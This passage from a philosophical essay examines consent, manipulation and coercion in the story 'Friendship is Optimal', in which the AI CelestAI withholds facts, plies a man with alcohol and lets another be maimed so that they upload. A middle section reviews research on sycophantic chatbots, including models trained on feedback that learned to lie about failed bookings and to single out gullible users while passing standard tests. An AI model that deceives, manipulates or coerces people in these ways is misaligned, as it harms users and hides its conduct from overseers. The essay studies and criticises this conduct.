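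Nobody can say for certain which of these would have changed David's answer, but CelestAI can make a very good guess, and its guesses affect what it says. If knowing about the planets would make no difference to his decision, CelestAI could tell him in ten seconds. If it expects him to refuse once he knows, it has a strong reason to keep quiet. So when CelestAI withholds a fact that would be easy to mention, that fact is more likely than usual to be one that would make him refuse. A human salesman often leaves things out because he forgets them or doesn't know what the customer cares about, but CelestAI rarely leaves things out for those reasons.

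Many facts could have been deal-breakers for Lars too. He cares about money and status, and he might have refused if he had foreseen that he would later agree to have his mind altered. But the deal-breaker view doesn't account for his drunkenness, since CelestAI could tell him all the relevant facts and he could still be too drunk to use them. This fits the broader point in *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2020) that manipulation can't simply be a form of deception, because people play on each other's emotions without hiding it and advertisers manipulate without misleading anyone.

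### An adviser who wants what you want

CelestAI's defenders can fairly object to comparing it to an unusually gifted salesman, because a salesman wants the commission and CelestAI wants to satisfy David's values. A good friend also chooses which truths to tell you, waits for the right moment and phrases them so that you'll listen. David couldn't absorb every fact about uploading in a lifetime of study, so somebody has to choose what he hears. An honest adviser who knows exactly what he cares about seems ideal for this, and on this view CelestAI only helps him choose well.

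Some of the literature defends manipulation in certain cases. Gorin describes a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's own considered judgements. He thinks this is manipulation but isn't wrong, because the patient isn't responding to reasons well enough and good reasons support the decision from the patient's own point of view. Perhaps loneliness clouds David's judgement as depression clouds the patient's.

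This defence hurts CelestAI's case more than it helps. If David is too unhappy to respond properly to reasons, he probably isn't competent to consent to something irreversible. CelestAI might then be justified in rescuing him, as it might be with Rachel, but his agreement would add little to that justification. If he does respond properly to reasons, Gorin's first ground for excusing the doctor doesn't apply.

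CelestAI's defenders might like another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from doing so. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, though an honest way of doing it would have been better. But Irving is helping Tonya keep to a decision she has already made, whereas David hadn't decided whether to upload and Lars had more or less decided against it.

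CelestAI used only conversation with David because that was enough. If he had rejected its honest advice, it would have looked for another method, as it would with Miriam. By contrast, a human friend, Ruth, who gave David exactly the same speech would drop the subject if he said no. The claim about CelestAI is more than speculation, because alcohol was involved in its dealings with Lars, who was hostile to it.

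We can learn about CelestAI from what it would have done to a more stubborn David, but the actual David never got that treatment, and it isn't obvious how it could make the reasons he heard any worse. An accurate map is just as accurate if the shopkeeper would have sold you a false one for a bigger profit. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and defines only the former.

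It starts to matter once David draws conclusions from what CelestAI doesn't say. People do this constantly with advisers they trust. If Ruth knows all about Equestria and mentions no terrible drawback, he can reasonably infer that there isn't one. Suppose he begins by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of some fact that would make him refuse. Ruth would tell him about such a fact 95 per cent of the time. When she says nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 1 per cent:

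0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

If CelestAI would always keep such a fact to itself, its silence is not evidence, and David should stay at 20 per cent. If he assumes that CelestAI is like Ruth, he will be badly overconfident, even though it has told him nothing false. The map comparison fails here because David also relies on what CelestAI leaves out.

CelestAI's defenders can also argue that it wouldn't want to upload David if a drawback really made his life worse by his own values, so its eagerness is good evidence that he will be better off. That is a fair point if CelestAI measures his values accurately, but it concerns only the overall balance of those values. David might gain a lot from companionship and lose a little because he hates what happens to the aliens. The total would still favour emigrating, yet he might refuse to go if he knew about the aliens. CelestAI's good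 will therefore gives him reason to expect a satisfying life, but it doesn't assure him that he would have agreed to upload had he known the facts.

CelestAI could remove this fault by telling David plainly that it chooses its words to get him to agree and leaves out whatever might stop him. He could then stay at 20 per cent and decide whether to take the risk. But the warning might not stop the persuasion from working. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

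### Where the accounts disagree

The theories of manipulation give these answers, assuming that Lars knew he was drinking and was properly drunk:

| Account of manipulation | Did CelestAI manipulate David? | Did CelestAI manipulate Lars? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Probably | Probably not |
| Faulty attitudes, by CelestAI's standards | Probably not | Yes |
| Faulty attitudes, by objective standards | Only if his hopes or fears were mistaken | Yes |
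| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes |

Noggle's account, applied using CelestAI's own standards, nearly reverses the verdicts of the hidden-influence account. On the hidden-influence account, manipulation depends on whether the target can see what is happening to him, and CelestAI works on David far more subtly than on Lars. On Noggle's account, it depends on the condition of the resulting attitudes, which is much worse in Lars. On Klenk's account, both cases count as manipulation because the test is how CelestAI chose its methods, and it chose them the same way each time.

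If Lars was drunk, he was not competent to consent, whether or not what happened to him counts as manipulation, so the disagreement matters less in his case. On the hidden-influence account, CelestAI could still have wronged him in some other way.

This matters a good deal for David, because he was competent and may have heard nothing but the truth. His consent isn't void just because CelestAI would have turned to worse methods. The better argument against it is that he relied on CelestAI's silence. If CelestAI let him assume there was no fact that would have made him refuse, when there was one, then his consent fails for lack of information, on Dougherty's view and probably on any view that counts misleading silence as deception. If there was no such fact, his consent was probably good enough, even though he relied on an adviser he had no reason to trust that much.

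## Whether real AI systems resemble CelestAI

CelestAI worked out which words were most likely to get David to agree, and much of the case against counting his agreement as consent depends on that. Iceman no longer expects AI systems to work this way. If Iceman is right, the story may be a poor guide to the chatbots people use, although a chatbot could still influence people without calculating anything about them.

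### Iceman's reassessment

*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, by Iceman, describes the kind of AI that people who worried about AI often had in mind in the early 2010s. It would reason with symbols and try to maximise a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Somebody would write a "seed AI" that kept improving its own source code. Because human values are complex and fragile, that person would probably get the formula wrong, and the AI's goals would then conflict with what people want. CelestAI closely matches this description, including the slightly wrong formula.

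Iceman argues that AI hasn't developed like this. Nobody writes a formula defining ChatGPT's goals. Developers train a network to predict text and then adjust it to give better answers. The network has no explicit list of scores for possible futures to consult before it replies.

This is a good objection to much of the plot, because CelestAI exploits the exact wording of its restrictions, such as its program's definition of coercion, and a language model has no such definition in its code. But something can be well suited to influencing others without planning to. Some moths look like bark because birds ate the ones that were easier to see. Training could similarly leave a chatbot with habits that win people over, because developers kept whatever users liked.

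### What training on approval rewards

Developers train many language models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to build a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

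Suppose a user is wrong about something, and an untrained model would agree 30% of the time and correct the user 70% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and β is 1, the chance of agreement after training is

0.30e / (0.30e + 0.70) ≈ 0.54

With β at 2, it is about 0.76. The model becomes much more agreeable without forming any plan about the user. If it had initially agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 1 would raise that to less than 3%, so training does little damage to a model that already corrects the mistake reliably. If people preferred corrections, the same procedure would make the model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewards favouring agreement are common but far from universal.

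*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that produced worse behavior than agreement. The researchers took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool was broken. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them to give in. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

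The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users gullible. The chatbot learned to identify those users from information about their character and encourage only them, giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. This resembles CelestAI more than ordinary flattery does, because the chatbot treated people differently according to what worked on them.

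Attempts to correct the problem also went roughly as they would with CelestAI. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. CelestAI similarly turns to telling selected truths if Hanna bans alcohol, though the booking assistant found this loophole without a table of expected values.

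Williams and colleagues also had the trained therapist chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so talk of the user's welfare is very weak evidence that a system is treating the user properly. The justifications don't show that the chatbot meant well, because, as the researchers point out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

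No real person took part, and some of the simulated users were much easier to please with bad advice than real ones would be. The same limitation applies to *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

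There is also evidence that approval isn't the main source of flattery in ordinary chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. In all nine comparisons, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the self-image test, scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84% at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers.

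These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, who trained models directly on users' reactions, including those of some deliberately gullible users. Yang and colleagues studied conventional training, in which approval plays a smaller part. The source of the flattery matters for the comparison with CelestAI. A chatbot that has only copied a flattering style will probably use it on everyone, whether or not it works, while one trained on each user's approval can learn what that user responds to.

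### Flattery and goodbyes in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite a report from that year in which OpenAI attributes regressions in a model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Their theory predicts this effect, but a company's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues note that some users had come to depend on GPT-4o, and that cases of reinforced delusions and suicide have led to lawsuits against OpenAI.

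Flattery can affect how people treat each other as well as what they believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment in which people talked live with an AI about a conflict. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.06 points more in the right, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who got the non-sycophantic version. They also trusted the AI more and were about half a point more likely to want to use it again, so a company that chose between the versions by how many users came back would pick the sycophantic one.

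The makers of companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six of these apps by having GPT play a user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

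Butterscotch could use any of these tactics on David, but the apps use them to keep a user chatting for another few minutes, which is far less than consent to uploading, and the user can close the window. A language model played the user in this experiment, so the results show what the apps say but not how well it works on people.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call all of these "disempowerment", a word also used more broadly for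 humanity losing control of its future.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Typically, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that other people were plotting against them, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote a complete script for a romantic exchange.

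Claude also did the classifying. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The rates are therefore rough, but the contrast between relationships and software is probably too large to be an artefact of bad ratings.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. However, people who rate conversations may differ from people who don't, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious answer.

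Some people did regret what followed. In one group of about fifty cases, people had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to. Many came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, and rated conversations with such signs scored well below average.

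Signs that someone had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%. Most of these people said they still believed it and expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of the belief. They also gave Claude above-average ratings. So a person may approve of a conversation, act on it and remain content because it misled them.

The study can detect regret only if the person returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so the true amount of regret is probably higher than these figures. It can't measure what share of the people who gave a thumbs-up changed their minds a month later.

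Two other findings make Claude look less like CelestAI. Users mostly asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back, whereas CelestAI seeks out people who have refused. The researchers also used 360 artificial prompts, designed to invite disempowering answers, to test one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, although users' raw approval would apparently have rewarded them.

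### How well AI persuades when told to

Claude's users mostly wanted agreement or advice. CelestAI's task is closer to changing the mind of someone who disagrees. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in opinion relative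 to that of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It didn't significantly improve their results.

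Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

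CelestAI persuades David by knowing him well and choosing its words to suit him, whereas these models mainly gave strangers a great many arguments. Their method is still a problem for informed consent, because people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Someone deciding whether to emigrate could feel thoroughly informed after such a conversation but be wrong about most of what they thought they had learned.

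The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The models in all four experiments tried to persuade people because the researchers told them to. Iceman's objection doesn't apply, since a system with no goal of its own can still pursue one that somebody types into it. It may or may not manipulate people in the process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

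### How far this is from emigration

Nobody in these experiments agreed to anything like having their body destroyed. The most anyone could give up in the donation experiment was £1, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher. They also didn't test speech, face-to-face conversation or persuaders people already knew and trusted.

Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That rate would fall over repeated conversations, probably very steeply, because the people still opposed after ten conversations would be those whom ten had failed to persuade. Assuming a constant 48% can make real AI systems look close to CelestAI, since 35 conversations each would then reduce eight billion opponents to about one, as at the end of the story. Someone who can be persuaded on a British policy question in a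 quarter of an hour may also be immovable about their own death.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections, where people have time to reconsider, but much less so about emigration, because CelestAI needs a person's agreement to last only until the upload, after which they can't withdraw it.

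CelestAI is also far more patient than the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users. Winning over a hostile man like Lars over several years is much harder than getting a thumbs-up on the next message. Williams and colleagues mostly trained their chatbots on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot didn't become significantly more harmful. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, so this limit, found in one 2024 experiment, may not last.

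A real system could be more persuasive than these experiments suggest if it had talked to the same person for years. Companion apps already talk to the same people day after day, and some of Claude's users described it as a partner or said they couldn't make decisions without it. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effects of repeated conversation still need testing. Someone who has confided in an AI for five years might follow its advice on a serious matter, or might have learned to discount it.

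Even so, the systems in these studies could do little to people except talk to them. A person who disliked what the AI said could close the window and go back to a world with open shops and friends who disagreed with the AI. The last holdouts against CelestAI no longer had such a world, because most people had already emigrated.

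## Pressure from a world that is emptying

Someone who refuses to upload in CelestAI's first year goes home to a town with neighbours, a pharmacy and running water, but someone who refuses twenty years later may go home to a street of empty houses. CelestAI doesn't think this makes later consent invalid. It tells Lars that putting people in a situation where their own choices make them more likely to upload isn't coercion.

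The phrase "their own choices" does little to establish whether people's consent is valid. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also makes a choice, and a sensible one. If his agreement is invalid, the reason has to do with how his options became so poor.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Much of the modern debate about coercion starts from a definition Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which one person coerces another not to do something if he credibly tells her that he will make doing it worse for her than not doing it, and she refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence. Here the action is staying on Earth. CelestAI doesn't announce that it will punish people who stay, so on this definition it coerces hardly any of the emigrants. The definition also requires the pressure to succeed. The last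 man on Earth never gave in, so nothing CelestAI did to his surroundings could count as coercing him to upload.

CelestAI does make people a conditional proposal, since they get Equestria only if they emigrate. Almost any offer can sound like a threat when phrased this way. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with a cure. The usual test compares the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, her situation without the proposal. Without the robber's proposal, his victim would keep her wallet and stay unhurt, so he is threatening her. A travel agent's customer who pays nothing gets no holiday, but she wouldn't have had one without the proposal either, so the agent is only making an offer. By this test CelestAI makes an offer in its first year, because people who refuse carry on with their lives.

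Twenty years later, it is much less clear what "normal" means. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. If the baseline is what the slave can predict, refusing leaves him no worse off, so the proposal is an offer. If the baseline is how people ought to treat him, the proposal is a threat, which seems right. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the person prefers when the two differ.

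A woman in an empty street would prefer to compare CelestAI's proposal with life in her old town, but her preference alone can't settle whether that is the right baseline. Michael Gorr wanted the person's preferences to set the baseline in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company would be coercing customers when it threatens to cut off those who don't pay. The woman would likewise prefer that nobody had left, but it doesn't follow that anyone has threatened her.

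Alan Wertheimer's test is more useful here. A proposal is coercive under this test if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to accept. A person whose town has no water could easily meet the second condition. The first depends on what CelestAI owes her and how her street came to be empty.

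### The dying and Rachel

CelestAI didn't cause the terminally ill emigrants' illnesses. If they refuse, they die when they would have died anyway. By Nozick's and Wertheimer's tests, CelestAI is therefore making them an offer, as the drug company does.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone took the alternatives away. Imagine two passengers on the last ferry from a flooding island. One boards only because she would drown otherwise. The other had already booked a ticket to see his sister and would have boarded anyway. They have the same options, but only he boards voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense. Similarly, emigrating is not voluntary for a man who does it only because he is dying, but it is for another patient on his ward who has wanted to be a pony since the game came out.

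It would be very odd to conclude that the first man's consent is invalid. People agree to chemotherapy because the alternative is death, and doctors rightly act on their agreement. If a lack of acceptable alternatives voided consent, doctors couldn't get valid consent from the patients who most needed treatment. So consent must require a weaker kind of voluntariness than Olsaretti describes. Her account still explains why the first man's agreement is poor evidence that he likes the idea of Equestria.

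Measuring how much pressure he feels doesn't help either. Joel Feinberg tied coercion to the pressure a proposal puts on a person's will, judged by that person's own fears. On this view, very tempting offers are coercive, and someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back could be coerced by patting. A cure for a fatal disease is about as tempting as an offer can get, and nobody thinks that is a reason to withhold it.

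A better complaint is about the terms of the offer. Only CelestAI can save the dying man, and it will do so only if he lives permanently as a pony in a world it runs. Suppose it could also cure him and send him home. A doctor who could easily cure a patient, but would do so only if he moved onto her estate for good, would be exploiting him even though she had nothing to do with his illness. David Zimmerman, who thinks some offers are coercive, accepts that this kind of criticism can apply to proposers who didn't cause the other person's plight. Lars makes money when people emigrate, and CelestAI gets what Hanna built it to pursue.

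Joan McGregor would go further and call it coercion. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, it can influence whether some great evil happens to them, and it takes advantage of this. No one else can save the dying man, and CelestAI can decide whether he lives. But a surgeon who alone can perform an operation has the same power over her patients, and she takes advantage of it only if she attaches conditions that the operation doesn't need. If uploading is the only way to save the man, CelestAI's offer is much closer to that of a surgeon who adds no such conditions. His consent is more doubtful if CelestAI could have cured him, especially if it never mentioned the cure.

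Rachel also came to CelestAI under pressure that it hadn't created. She should have had a home without abuse, and compared with that, refusing would leave her far worse off. But her mother would be responsible for that wrong. A neighbour who offers shelter to a runaway doesn't coerce her just because her home is frightening.

The neighbour, though, can take Rachel in for a night and phone someone, while CelestAI takes her in on condition that she never becomes human again. Rachel's fear is an excellent reason to give her refuge from her mother, but it doesn't justify making her a filly permanently before she is old enough to decide.

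Accepting a child's yes also gives other people a reason to pressure a child into saying it. John Stuart Mill argued that if the law permits children to work exhausting hours, someone can always compel them to. Rachel ran away on her own initiative, but another girl's mother might want to be rid of her, drive her to the upload centre and coach her on the way. CelestAI's consent rule would treat the two girls identically because it requires only the words.

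### How free choices can empty a town

The pressure on later emigrants came largely from other people's departures. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must leave before she does. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. Ines, whose threshold is 0, emigrates because she feels like it. The person with a threshold of 1 follows, which makes two departures, so the person with a threshold of 2 goes, and this continues until the town is empty.

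If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and everyone else's is unchanged, Ines emigrates, nobody follows, and 99 people stay. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used nearly the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain how one crowd could riot while another with almost identical members only watched one troublemaker break a window.

CelestAI can restart the departures with one conversation. If any one of the 99 accepts its offer, two people will have gone. That is enough for whoever has a threshold of 2 to leave, and the rest follow as before, so CelestAI doesn't have to speak to the other 98. The person it persuades doesn't need to be influential, so it can pick the loneliest man in town, someone like David, and offer him Butterscotch.

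The thresholds show when people leave but not why. Perhaps a woman with a threshold of 50 has wanted to see Equestria for years but won't go without her friends. If most of the town feels this way, the 99 were waiting for one another, and CelestAI helped them by getting someone to go first. If each of them gains as much from uploading as Miriam the schoolteacher would have, 60 points, then David's agreement is worth 99 × 60 = 5,940 points to CelestAI. CelestAI would then have far more reason to manipulate him than if his agreement affected only him.

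Or perhaps people leave because the town gets worse. Suppose each of the 99 values Equestria at 50 and life in the full town at 50 plus their own threshold. Each departure, such as the baker's or the bus driver's, lowers the town's value by one point. A woman with a threshold of 80 values the full town at 130. She stays through 79 departures and leaves after the 80th, when the town is worth no more to her than Equestria.

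Nobody makes a mistake, because each person picks an option at least as good as any other open to her at the time. But the 99 began with lives worth about 100 on average and finish with lives worth 50, and every one of them would have voted for nobody to leave. So each emigrant's free choice doesn't show that she wanted the result, or even that she prefers it to what she had.

An AI that simply added up how satisfied people were would not restart the departures in this second town, because the residents would lose more than 4,700 points by their own ranking. CelestAI might restart them anyway, because a happy evening in a town without ponies may add little to its total.

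CelestAI can adjust Equestria to suit anyone, so a defender could reasonably doubt that it would ever be worth only half as much as an ordinary town. That could happen only if people cared about something Equestria can't give them, such as living in this particular town or still being needed there.

### What those who stay could complain of

Ines didn't wrong her neighbours by leaving. They had no more right to keep her than a baker has to keep his customers, and if she needed their permission, any one of 99 people could veto her decision. She might have had duties to particular people. A father owes his children more than a goodbye, and a doctor who promised to stay until a replacement arrived should keep her promise. But these duties come from being a parent or making a promise, and most emigrants could meet them and still leave.

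Small towns lose people to cities in much the same way. School leavers move away, the school closes because it has too few children, and then families with children leave too. The people who remain often struggle, but hardly anyone thinks those who left wronged them. It would be unfair to judge emigrants to Equestria more strictly just because they became ponies.

Ordinary emigration, however, slows itself in some ways. As people leave, houses get cheaper and employers who can't find staff pay more, which draws others in. Someone might come back from the city to look after her mother and end up reopening the café. Nobody comes back from Equestria, however cheap the houses get. The city also keeps supplying the town with food, electricity and doctors, and many governments pay for post and ambulances in places that could never afford them, partly because they think they owe something to people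 who stay. When everywhere is emptying at once, only CelestAI could provide that support.

CelestAI chooses whom to approach and can predict who will follow, whereas most small towns decline without anyone planning it. It is harder to judge whether this gives those who stay a complaint. Suppose a landlord who wants his building empty offers every tenant a generous sum to leave, beginning with the woman who runs the tenants' association because he expects others to follow her. The last tenant, Mrs Okafor, now lives on a silent corridor and misses her friends, and the landlord then stops repairing the lift.

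He clearly wrongs her over the lift, because he owes her a working one. The payments are harder to judge. Grant Lamond holds that the wrong in a coercive threat is the proposal to disadvantage someone precisely because she doesn't want it. Similar reasoning might condemn the landlord for picking his first tenant in order to isolate the last. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a host who deliberately seats his social rival between two bores needs no special justification, since nobody has a right to good company at dinner. Mrs Okafor probably has no right to particular neighbours either. If the landlord pays her neighbours honestly and keeps the building in good repair, he treats her unkindly but probably doesn't wrong her.

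CelestAI wasn't always honest with people, which could give those who stay a stronger complaint. Suppose it got David to go by misleading him about Butterscotch. In the town of 100, his departure led the other 98 to leave. All 98 may have been sober and well informed, but they chose in a town that CelestAI had begun to empty by deceiving David.

A defender of CelestAI can reply that it deceived only David. If a thief robs a grocer and the shop closes, the thief has wronged the grocer, while her customers have merely lost a convenient place to shop. That seems right if the thief only wanted the money. But if he robbed her so that her customers would have to shop at his own store, they could reasonably resent him too, and he could not fairly tell them that they chose his store freely. CelestAI approached David in the example because it expected the others to follow. On the most plausible view,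 the 98 have a complaint if CelestAI started the collapse dishonestly, and a much weaker one if it only made David an honest offer that he liked.

Zimmerman supplies a baseline that fits this case. In his example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than nothing, but if she is destitute only because the employer stops people from building boats, the right comparison is with the life she could have reached by boat, and Zimmerman therefore calls the offer coercive. The baseline for the 98 would be the life they had before CelestAI deceived David. It doesn't change for the terminally ill, since CelestAI didn't interfere with their health.

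### The last holdouts

Iceman's story says little about the people who held out longest. *Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No*, by another writer, Defoloce, is about them, but its details are Defoloce's own and not part of Iceman's account. According to TV Tropes, about 55,000 people are left when it takes place, and CelestAI expects that number to fall to about 50,000 by the end of the year. Most cities are deserted, packs of feral dogs hunt people, and some survivors have lost their minds. A former investment banker burns all the money he can find because he believes it will help the economy.

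Greg, a former American soldier, works for CelestAI. He escorts people who are willing to upload but can't reach a centre on their own, and several of them are close to death when he finds them. CelestAI tells him where to find supplies, sometimes from the memories of people it has uploaded, and it can adjust power grids and water supplies to make his life easier. So it could relieve at least some of the hardship that other holdouts put up with. A government that wanted to give people a fair choice between moving and staying would keep the water running. If CelestAI lets the water stop for people it wants to upload, it is doing what the landlord did with the lift, provided it owes them water. It probably does, since it did so much to remove the people who used to supply that water.

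Greg refuses to emigrate. He thinks of Equestria as an amusement park and says, "Out here, I can still matter." CelestAI eventually tells him that it no longer needs him and won't give him any more missions, and he tries to drown his sorrows. The missions were his strongest tie to the outside world, but an employer may generally stop employing someone, and Greg had no right to be useful. CelestAI may therefore have been entitled to pressure him by withdrawing them, however calculated that was.

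After a scheme to get him infected fails, CelestAI lets an explosion maim him on one last mission, so that he must upload or bleed to death. He loses an arm, part of a leg and the sight of one eye. A robot in the form of Fluttershy, a pony from the television series, then offers him a last chance to upload, and he accepts.

If the comparison starts when Fluttershy arrives, Greg is in the same position as a terminally ill patient, and she is offering to save his life. Zimmerman's baseline starts earlier, when Greg still has both arms, and implies that CelestAI coerced him, which is more sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that disputes of this kind may be mostly verbal, because the coercion lies in the earlier act that ruined the person's options. That seems right about Greg. Withdrawing Fluttershy's offer would have made things worse for him, so the offer can't be the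 main thing CelestAI did wrong.

Scott Anderson's account applies more directly to the earlier act. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he criticises Nozick for saying too little about what enables anyone to coerce. A child with a water pistol can satisfy all of Nozick's conditions on the coercer by making a threat and believing that it will work. The child lacks the gunman's power, which depends partly on who might stop the gunman or retaliate afterwards. On Anderson's own view, coercion means enforcing a decision about what another person will do through force, violence or threats of them, so it can happen without any proposal. Persuading a town's pharmacist to emigrate isn't coercion in this sense, but maiming a man until he can't survive outside Equestria very nearly is, even if CelestAI only let the explosion happen.

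Anderson's point about other people stepping in also implies that each person who emigrates, however freely, leaves the others a little easier to coerce, even when CelestAI isn't using the emptying against anyone. A company that cut off a man's water to make him sign a contract would ordinarily have to deal with his neighbours, the newspapers and a court. Once only 55,000 people remain, scattered across the world, hardly anyone is left to object.

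Greg went on the mission despite repeated warnings that it would kill him, and CelestAI's defenders could cite this in its favor. But he accepted the danger in order to help, not so that CelestAI could use his injuries to make him upload. CelestAI admits how much it manipulated him only after he has emigrated.

Greg's agreement still counts for something. Suppose a surgeon who badly wants to operate on a cyclist loosens his brakes. He crashes and, lying in the road, agrees to the operation. The surgeon should operate, because it would be monstrous to leave him there. Another surgeon who knew nothing about the brakes could rely completely on his consent, but the first can't use it to answer his complaint that she caused the crash. In the same way, Greg's agreement gives CelestAI good reason to upload him before he bleeds to death, but it doesn't excuse CelestAI for bringing him to that point.

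The comparison with surgery assumes that uploading Greg saves his life, and Greg isn't sure that it does. According to TV Tropes, he sometimes suggests that CelestAI kills the people it uploads, though he also believes he is saving lives by taking people to the upload centres.

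## Informed consent when it is disputed whether uploading is survival

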